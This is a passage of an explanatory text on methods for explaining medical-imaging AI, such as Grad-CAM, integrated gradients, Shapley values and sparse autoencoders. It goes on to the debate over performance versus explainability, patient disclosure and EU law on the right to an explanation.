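The simplest attribution map uses gradients. The gradient of the pneumonia score y with respect to a pixel x_i, written ∂y/∂x_i, measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the gradients for all 50,000 pixels of an X-ray in one backward pass through the layers. Some versions multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, similar to multiplying a coefficient by its variable in a linear model.

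A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in an input, so it can miss a feature that determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input. An X-ray score could level off in the same way once a shadow is dense enough, and the map would then omit the shadow that caused the flag. Selvaraju and colleagues add that fine-grained gradient maps look nearly identical for different labels, which is the fault in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute.

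Grad-CAM takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The feature maps there, also called channels, respond to large patterns but still record roughly where each pattern occurred. For every channel A_k, the program averages the gradient over all positions to get a weight α_k. It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with zero:

α_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂A_k

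map = max(0, α_1 A_1 + α_2 A_2 + …)

Here is the calculation for a tiny layer with two channels of 2 by 2 positions and invented numbers.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, value | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Channel 2, value | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Weighted total | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
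| Grad-CAM map | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.2 for channel 2, so the top left position gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.0. The software stretches the four results over the film, and the upper left is highlighted. Because the bottom half shows only zeros, a reader can't see that it counted against pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues recover this information by reversing the sign of the gradients, which here would give 0.6 and 0.5 in the bottom row and zero in the top.

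In a network like CheXNet, which averages each channel and then takes one weighted sum, the gradient is the same at every position in a channel. The weighted totals therefore add up to the logit exactly, apart from a constant, so the map accurately represents the network's last step until Grad-CAM drops the negative values. The map does not show how the backbone computed its channels. It is also coarse, with only 7 by 7 positions for the whole chest, and has the same problem with location as ProtoPNet's heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a Grad-CAM map can locate the cat in a photograph without showing why the network classified it as a tiger cat.

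Coarse maps can still be useful to a developer. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It was right only 82% of the time on new pictures, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90%.

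### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the flat function by collecting gradients along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an image meant to contain no evidence, and usually a black one. It fades the real image x in gradually and averages each pixel's gradient on the way:

contribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

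where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (full image). For the flat function with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. It averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, the full change in the output.

This agreement always holds under a rule called completeness, by which the contributions of all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′). If a film scores 0.90 and a black image scores 0.02, the contributions sum to 0.88. In practice, a program approximates the integral in 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is too far from this difference. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions received positive contributions and their interiors received negative ones. Grad-CAM cannot show this much detail.

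The choice of baseline changes the map of a given decision. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0, so it gets no credit however the network uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so the map for a pneumothorax may give almost no credit to the pocket of air that a radiologist would point to.

A correct sum does not prove that it is divided correctly among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues presented their straight path as the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it adds further conditions that make the method unique. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths also satisfy completeness,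 so two maps can both add up to 0.88 but divide it differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues also state that their method does not cover interactions between pixels or the logic of the network.

### Masking parts of the image

A more direct approach is to hide part of the image and run the network again. The program divides the image into regions and keeps some of them, which Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write as

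masked image = m × original + (1 − m) × baseline

with m equal to 1 in the regions it keeps and 0 elsewhere. Take the X-ray model that had learned to recognise the mark of a portable scanner, and suppose that it gives these pneumonia scores:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Lung and mark | 0.90 |
| Mark only | 0.85 |
| Lung only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Three well-known methods turn such scores into a map. One of them, RISE, generates many random masks and combines them, weighting each by the score it produced (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026, *Learn to Rank*). A region's importance is in effect the average score of the images in which it stayed visible, so the lung gets (0.90 + 0.20)/2 = 0.55 and the mark gets (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875.

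LIME fits a simple formula to the scores. If all four images count equally, the best fit is roughly

score = 0.11 + 0.075 × lung + 0.725 × mark

where "lung" and "mark" are 1 if visible and 0 if not. LIME normally gives more weight to lightly masked images, because it aims to imitate the network only in the neighbourhood of the original. Rudin's argument about imitations applies to LIME more than to any other method here.

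Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The program adds the regions one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. The lung raises the score by 0.10 when added first and by 0.05 when added after the mark, so its value is 0.075. The mark raises it by 0.75 when added first and by 0.70 when added after the lung, so its value is 0.725. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the scores of the full image and the blank one. Shapley values therefore obey completeness, as integrated gradients do, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while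 Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

The drawback is the number of images to test. Ten regions allow 1,024 combinations, and 64 regions allow more than ten billion billion, so programs have to sample or search. A greedy search repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most, which takes 2,080 runs of the network to rank all 64 regions. It can also miss regions that matter only in combination, so Gu and colleagues' TRACE samples whole sets of a fixed size and concentrates on the kind that score well. In tests on two vision-language models that wrongly reported objects in pictures, a single mask chosen by TRACE corrected 94% of the errors in one model and 96% in the other. To reduce computation, Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate network to predict, in one pass, which pixels would change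 the score most if removed.

Masked images may be unlike anything in the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because evidence is missing. Hiding one region at a time also fails when evidence is duplicated. If either of two shadows is enough for the model to flag an image, hiding just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

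### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer produces its own record of which patches influenced which, in the attention weights of each layer. The record for a single layer can mislead, because the patches have already exchanged information in earlier layers. Attention rollout therefore multiplies the tables of weights from all the layers:

rollout = Ã_L × … × Ã_2 × Ã_1, with Ã = (A + I)/2

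A is a layer's table of attention weights, and I stands for the part of each list that the layer carries forward unchanged. Leaving I aside, suppose the class token in the last layer draws 70% from patch P and 30% from patch Q. In the layer before, P drew half its content from itself and half from Q, while Q drew only on itself. Q's real share is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65 and P's is 0.35, although the last layer's weights alone would put P well ahead.

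Rollout gives the same map for every label because nothing in the calculation refers to a particular finding. Gradient-weighted versions give each label its own map. A common one multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen label's logit with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and combines the layers as before. If more attention to Q would lower the pneumonia score, that link disappears from the pneumonia map. Schinagl and colleagues caution that all such methods may under-represent the parts of a transformer that do not use attention. Between rounds of attention, each list passes through ordinary layers that can change its meaning completely.

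### Explanations that go beyond location

None of these maps show what the network detected in a highlighted region. One remedy is to show the doctor a counterfactual image, the same film altered just enough to change the result. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, generates such images for brain scans and tuberculosis X-rays. Earlier methods pasted in a square from another picture or filled a region with preset values, which rarely produced a believable scan. Murtaza uses a generative adversarial network, in which one part creates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The network is also trained so that an image converted from diseased to healthy and back matches the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. Subtracting the healthy version from the original shows what would have to disappear for the result to change to healthy.

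Murtaza wants the difference to cover every visible sign of disease, including signs a classifier doesn't need. That may suit a radiologist, but it makes the picture a weaker explanation of a particular classifier, which may use only one of those signs. Someone has to run the altered image through the hospital's own model to confirm that the result changes.

Another approach, described in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), looks for the parts of training images that shaped a prediction. It calculates how the network's weights would have to change to fit a training image better, and does the same for the new image. If the two changes point in the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, the training image supported the prediction. The gradient of that cosine with respect to the training image's pixels shows which part of the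 image mattered. For a false pneumonia flag, this could bring up a dozen old films with the scanner mark highlighted in each. Turek describes a simpler tool for pneumothorax that shows the radiologist example films with and without the condition, chosen to teach her how the model decides.

Concept directions test a suspicion that somebody already has. Many patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, so a developer may suspect that the network detects the drain instead of the air. She collects films with drains and films without, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate their features. The direction v at right angles to its boundary points from "no drain" to "drain". For each new film, she computes

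sensitivity = ∂y/∂h · v

where h is the film's list of features and y its pneumothorax score. A positive value means that making the features more drain-like would raise the score. If that happens for 85 of 100 pneumothorax films, the concept scores 0.85 in the best-known version of the method, TCAV. The score counts how often the concept pushes upwards, not how hard, and it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

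Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the concepts for De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck model, need no such suspicion. An encoder converts an image's features h into a much longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from it:

z = max(0, W_e h + b), ĥ = W_d z + c

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_j. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active entries, so that only a handful of the thousands of entries in z represent each image. Each column of W_d is a direction among the features, and a person or a language model names it after looking at the images that activate it most. When the classifier head is a single weighted sum, an entry's contribution to a logit is its value multiplied by the effect of one unit of its direction. For example, if an entry that responds to drains has a value of 2.0, and one unit of its direction adds 1.2 to the pneumothorax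 logit, the entry adds 2.4 to that logit. A developer can set the entry to zero and see whether the flag disappears.

An autoencoder never rebuilds the features perfectly, so the list leaves out part of every decision. The names are also guesses, as they are for QPM's features, so an entry called "drain" may respond to any bright tube.

### Written reasons from vision-language models

A vision-language model can write down a reason for its answer. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, lists of numbers that the model processes together with the words of the question. The model then writes its response one token at a time, each roughly a word or part of a word. For each token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities, selects a token and adds it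 to the text. Asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, the model might write "The lower left lung is hazy" and then "Yes".

The model produces the sentence about the lung in the same way as the "Yes". It chooses words that are probable given the picture, the question and the words so far, so the sentence need not describe what made "Yes" probable. A model that has learned how radiologists write will tend to mention haziness when it reports pneumonia, even if its diagnosis depended mainly on the scanner mark. The reason is therefore another output of the black box, and needs explaining as much as the diagnosis does. A reason can influence the answer only if the model writes it first, because the model uses earlier words to choose later ones. Gong and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning did not fit the final answer.

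The link is weaker still when one model explains another. Gunning and Aha describe the idea of training a second network to write explanations, like image captions, without identifying the features the first network used. Such a network could describe an X-ray entirely accurately in a paragraph that has no connection with CheXNet's score.

Gong and colleagues try to check written reasons against the image. They calculate how much each visual token contributed directly to the logit of each word, then multiply the attention from image to reasoning by the attention from reasoning to answer. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the answer through the written reasoning. They then train the model further, rewarding it when the map falls inside boxes that people drew around the relevant objects. They call the result more faithful, but the reward measures agreement with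 human expectations, which is closer to plausibility. A model can use the right part of the lung and still describe it wrongly. The extra training also changes the model's answers, so the method alters the network it is meant to explain.

### Who can use which method

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly? | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
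| Grad-CAM | Which regions of the last feature maps raised this score? | Weights and feature maps | One forward and a partial backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | How do the pixels share the change from the baseline? | Weights | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| RISE, LIME, Shapley values | How does the score respond when regions disappear? | Scores only | Hundreds or thousands of forward passes |
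| Attention rollout | Which patches fed into the class token? | Attention weights, plus gradients for the weighted version | One forward pass, plus a backward pass for the weighted version |
| Counterfactual image | What would have to look different for another result? | Training images, and scores to check the result | Training a generator, then one pass per image |
| Training-image attribution | Which parts of which training images shaped this result? | Weights and training data | One gradient calculation per training image, then more for the maps |
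| Concept direction | Does the score depend on a concept that a person has named? | Weights, features and example images | One small classifier per concept, then a backward pass per image |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features has the network formed? | Features of many images | Training one extra network, then a short calculation per image |
| Written reason | What does the model write when someone asks why? | A prompt | One forward pass per token |

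A developer with the weights and the training data can use any method that suits the network's design. An auditor who can only submit images and read scores can do little besides masking, but masking works on almost any system that returns a number. A tester of a face-matching system could cover parts of the probe photograph and see how one candidate's similarity score changes, which might show that a hat or a shadow produced the match. A radiologist with a minute per film has time to look at a map or a pair of example films, but hardly any for a list of autoencoder features.

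Having many explanation methods lets engineers suit each audience, but it also lets a vendor try several and show doctors the most reassuring map. Two methods can give different maps of the same X-ray without either being wrong, and so can one method with two baselines. A hospital that buys post-hoc explanations should therefore have the contract specify the method, the layer and the baseline before anyone sees the maps.

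## The case for proof of performance instead of explanations

If a vendor can choose among several explanations of the same X-ray, a hospital might do better to ask for evidence that the model works. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for this view on Twitter in 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" At these rates, a ban would mean 100 fewer cures for every 1,000 patients.

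The example is persuasive partly because it takes the two cure rates as given. In practice, someone has to establish them for patients like the one choosing. The example also leaves out the option Rudin would look for, an interpretable model with the same 90% cure rate.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on results more than on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to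 prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancers and more deaths than the control group. London concludes that careful testing matters more than a plausible account when causes are poorly understood. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because a less accurate test misses more disease.

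The comparison with drugs is limited because a trial of a model goes out of date sooner than a trial of a drug such as aspirin. A pill has the same chemistry in every hospital, but the images a model receives change with the scanner, its settings and the local patients.

London also reinterprets a well-known argument for interpretability. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. He would approve each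 model only for the decision it has been tested on, as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. That is sound advice, but testing the network's accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. A visible weight for asthma gives a doctor the chance to notice that the model predicts the risk of death under usual care, when she needs to know the risk without intensive care.

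### Why explanations might do harm

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that an attribution map shows only a location, so a doctor has to supply the meaning herself and will tend to assume that the network used the sign she would have used. They still see a use for explanations in developing and auditing models, but for decisions about individual patients they would have doctors rely on thorough validation.

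Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, say that post-hoc explanations give "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a black box works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that these explanations can mislead an investigator looking for the cause of an error. If regulators approved only models that a simpler model could imitate well, developers might also have to give up accuracy, especially with images.

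Their alternative is the kind of trust doctors place in a prescription drug. Few doctors know the details of its trial, but they know that a regulator approved the drug and that other experts examined it. This works only if the examination took place. As Babic and colleagues themselves noted in 2021, most AI-based devices had reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. In many cases, doctors therefore had neither an explanation nor the evidence meant to replace it.

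They make one exception, for cases where a model's estimate of kidney damage decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because patients competing for treatment are owed a fair procedure with reasons known in advance.

### What counts as proof

A hospital that gives up explanations needs several kinds of evidence instead. One comes from testing the finished model on images from hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. London wants the model tested on several such sets of images, chosen to reflect the variety of real use, and wants a deliberate search for conditions in which its accuracy breaks down.

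An accurate model's flags can be less reliable in a new hospital because the disease is rarer there. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. In a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so half its flags are right. In a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 have it, the model flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so about one flag in twelve is right. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for American radiologists, offers an online calculator that uses a practice's own disease rates to predict how often a commercial product's flags will be right.

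Results by subgroup matter because an average can hide a failure. If a model is right for 95% of 900 patients in one group and 60% of 100 in another, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. An overall figure would also have hidden the gap between Black men and Black women in the National Physical Laboratory's face-recognition test. Small groups need extra data because, in a group of 20 patients, a single error changes the measured accuracy by five points.

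A prospective trial follows new patients and compares their care with and without the model. It is the only one of these tests that includes the doctor, who may ignore the model's correct flags or accept wrong ones. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a device performs "in the hands of its intended users", at least for higher-risk devices. London would measure effects on patients' health as well as the accuracy of the labels.

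Monitoring has to continue after release because products can perform differently in real use than in premarket tests, as the leaders of the ACR's commissions on quality and informatics observed, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. Somebody must also have a duty to act on the results. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describes an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody is clearly responsible for choosing, validating, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system. She proposes assigning these duties for every stage of a system's life and setting procedures for investigating incidents, telling patients and offering redress.

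Under a new accreditation programme from the American College of Radiology (ACR), assessors will check facilities for much of this list. The programme will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Assessors will look at how a facility selects, installs, monitors and governs its imaging AI, including staff training, security, continuous performance monitoring and local acceptance testing, in which a facility checks a product on site. Each facility will also keep an inventory of the AI it uses. The programme builds on a professional standard for imaging AI that the ACR approved earlier in 2026. The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices track performance.

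The programme accredits the facility rather than the model, which makes sense if performance depends on local scanners and patients. Until the pilot has run, nobody can know whether accredited facilities catch more failures than others. The same checklist would suit a police force, where an inspection would look for the guidance and audits that Robert Dillon's lawyers say were missing in his case.

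### What the public prefers

Advocates of proof of performance often assume that patients would choose accuracy over explanation. Researchers have tested this assumption, and the answers depend on the setting and the options they offered.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each brought together 18 people, chosen to resemble the population of England, for five days of expert evidence and discussion in February 2019. In four scenarios, the jurors chose among an expert system that was less accurate than a human expert but could explain itself fully, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that matched the expert and could explain itself partly, and a deep learning system that beat the expert without any explanation. The table gives the votes of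 all 36 jurors.

| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below expert accuracy, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Expert accuracy, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Above expert accuracy, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors reasoned that a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. They also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice. The criminal justice votes are the most relevant to police face matching, and in that setting 28 of 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation. But the comparison between settings was not entirely even, because in the health scenarios the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker, while in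 the others they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff.

A Danish survey seems to contradict the health results. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports how 1,027 adults each made 12 choices among imaginary hospital systems that differed in six features, and calculates each feature's share of importance from those choices. Whether the doctor kept responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8%, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for 6.6%. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility fell to 31.5%, but explanation (27.7%) again far outweighed performance (about 9%).

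This method measures a feature's importance only across the range that people are shown. In both surveys the worst system was as good as a doctor, so the low figure for performance means that people cared little about improvements beyond that level. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a system worse than a doctor would probably have changed the result.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,000 American adults, who imagined that an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph and chose between pairs of clinic visits. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI performed better than a specialist than if it performed worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician raised the likelihood by 18.4 points, approval by the US Food and Drug Administration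 by 11.1 and certification by the local hospital by 7.8. The survey did not offer explanations, so it doesn't show whether they matter more to people than accuracy. The results do suggest a difficulty for local testing, because it is the best way to learn how a model performs on a hospital's own patients, yet local certification swayed people least of the forms of certification.

Most jurors in the health scenarios passed over a partly explained system that already matched the experts, so the juries don't fit the idea that people insist on a doctor's standard and then prefer explanations to further gains. But that system's explanation identified only the important variables, not how they mattered, whereas the Danes could choose a system as explainable as a doctor. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a survey in which dermatology patients also put explanation ahead of accuracy,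 by 26.6% to 20.6%, and 41.6% would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decision.

In seven studies with 2,475 participants in total, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*) found that people's support for explanations depended on whether they had to give up accuracy to get them. When 261 Americans rated the importance of explanation from 1 to 5, the average stayed above 3.7 even for models that were 90% accurate. Another 1,344 positioned a slider between a completely accurate AI with no explanation and a completely explainable one with no accuracy, and on average they leaned towards accuracy. People rated explanation as more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but they were also more willing to give it up for accuracy under those conditions,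 though only slightly in the larger study. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy for participants as making fewer mistakes may have biased the result.

These findings go against the exception for dialysis machines, because kidneys for transplant are also scarce and 33 of 36 jurors still wanted the unexplained system. But a majority's preference does not determine what a hospital owes a patient it turns down, and most survey respondents do not expect to be that patient.

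### Replies to the performance-first view

A test can share the flaws of the training data. The X-ray model discussed earlier had learned to recognise the mark of a portable scanner. If a second hospital also uses portable scanners for its sickest patients, the mark predicts pneumonia there as well, and the model passes its outside validation. According to HealthExec, researchers who found such shortcuts in medical models warned that external validation alone may miss a badly behaved model. Supporters of the performance-first view can respond with a harder test, for example on a ward where every patient has a portable X-ray, so that the mark carries no information. But somebody has to suspect the mark before designing that test, and looking inside the model is one way to find it. The two sides partly agree on this point, since Ghassemi and her co-authors also want developers to use explanations.

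Another objection is that a model's average accuracy may not apply to a particular person. Suppose that 95% of a model's pneumonia flags are correct. A patient recovering from chest surgery may belong to a group for which only 70% are correct, and to a smaller group, surgical patients scanned on an older machine, that nobody has tested. For many medical decisions this is tolerable, because a flag leads to a CT scan or a second look, which can correct it. An arrest does harm before anyone corrects the mistake, so average accuracy is a poor reason to end an inquiry, though it can justify starting one.

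People also need to know the basis of a decision in order to contest it. A suspect can point out that the probe photograph is blurred or that he was in another city, but he cannot argue with a system's 95% success rate. One juror in van der Veer and colleagues' study objected to the unexplained transplant system because it left "no recourse when something goes wrong". This objection is a reason to supplement proof of performance more than a reason to reject it. Ploug and colleagues' list of what patients need in order to contest a diagnosis includes the main indicators behind it, but also the system's performance, its testing for bias and the division of responsibility between doctor and machine. Error rates on blurred photographs would help a suspect too, provided he learns that the search took place.

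### Are human experts any more transparent?

Defenders of black boxes answer that these objections hold models to a stricter standard than doctors. Doctors often adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested, and London observes that it may be unclear what information they used or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. The reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones, as Hatherley and colleagues also noted in defending approximate explanations. London concludes instead that such opacity is no reason to prefer a less accurate model, and he adds that a model is easier to check than a doctor. A hospital can run 10,000 archived films through a model, count the errors, and repeat the test after every update, which no radiologist could match.

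The comparison shows that opacity alone should not disqualify a model, but not that a track record is enough, because hospitals do not trust doctors on that basis alone. They also ask for second opinions and hold a named person responsible, which is what the Danish respondents cared about most. A colleague can ask a radiologist whether the line she took for the edge of a collapsed lung might be a fold of skin, and she can look again. Babic and colleagues suggest something similar for models, letting users change the input or add data and see how the output changes. A model also needs stronger evidence than an individual doctor does before it goes into use, because its blind spots affect patients at every hospital that installs it, while a radiologist's affect only her own.

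## The case for disclosure to the people affected, and what the law requires

A hospital can test its model on thousands of films and put a named radiologist in charge of every diagnosis without telling a patient that a model read her X-ray. Advocates of disclosure argue that people should know when a model has influenced a decision about them, understand the decision well enough to judge whether it could be wrong, and have a way to challenge it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), points out that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why it was made. BEUC is concerned with credit, insurance, jobs and housing, but the same applies to an arrested man who does not know that police found him through a face search.

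### Telling patients that a model took part

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) argues for disclosure in radiology, which accounts for most of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. The article opens with a patient whose doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm, which the doctor never mentioned, had ruled out cancer. Nobody could have explained the result if it had been wrong, and American law did not require anyone to tell her about the algorithm.

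Rodriguez bases the argument for disclosure on informed consent. Under the American case *Canterbury v. Spence*, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important when deciding whether to accept care. Courts already treat who makes the judgment as important, for example when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside firm reads the scan. Rodriguez thinks patients should also be told when a model shapes a diagnosis. The proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to tell patients about AI once it is a "meaningful participant" in the judgment rather than a background tool. It would not require them to explain how the model works, and it would not give patients a veto over AI or a right to a purely human reading.

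Because the rule doesn't require technical explanations, a hospital could comply with it today, whatever network it uses, and would not have to show patients a heatmap that might misrepresent how the network reached its result. The threshold for disclosure is harder to apply. Software that only reorders a radiologist's worklist does not identify any disease, but a patient whose image it puts last may wait hours longer for a diagnosis. If hospitals disclosed every such use, the notice could become another line on an admission form that few people read.

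Only a notice that goes to everyone can reach the patient in Rodriguez's example. A patient with a false alarm soon hears about it, because somebody orders another scan. But when a model and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient is told that her scan is clear and has no reason to ask anything. She would therefore learn nothing if information went only to people who ask for it, as some advocates would prefer.

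A notice alone is not enough for her to contest the diagnosis, because she would also need to know what the model reported, whether the radiologist agreed, and how often the model is wrong for patients like her. Contesting a decision also takes time, money and sometimes an expert witness, so the right helps least the people without them. Disclosure therefore cannot replace testing by the hospital or an auditor, though it can expose individual mistakes that a test of average accuracy would not.

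### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and, at least when a decision was fully automated, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

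The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information showed that she had very good credit, while the check that led to the refusal had found the opposite. The company therefore seems to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

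The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to give the woman the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check hers. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide the explanation even if the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In its press release, the Court said the purpose was to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

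Companies often object that their models are trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The ruling fits credit scores better than X-rays. A credit check uses items such as a date of birth and an address, so a person can understand and dispute a statement like "you would have passed at a different address". An X-ray model uses only the brightness of many thousands of pixels. Telling a patient that the model used her X-ray would identify the data without explaining the result, and listing the pixels that would have to change wouldn't explain it either. A counterfactual version of her X-ray comes closer to what the Court had in mind, but a doctor would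 still have to describe the difference in words.

The right also depends on the word "solely", which the Court of Justice read broadly in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score counts as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A patient could argue that a radiologist who accepts almost every flag draws strongly on the model's score, but *SCHUFA* was about contracts, and a court might not extend it to medicine.

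### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concern AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. Others qualify because they are products, or safety parts of products, that need an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and the hospital or police force that uses it the deployer.

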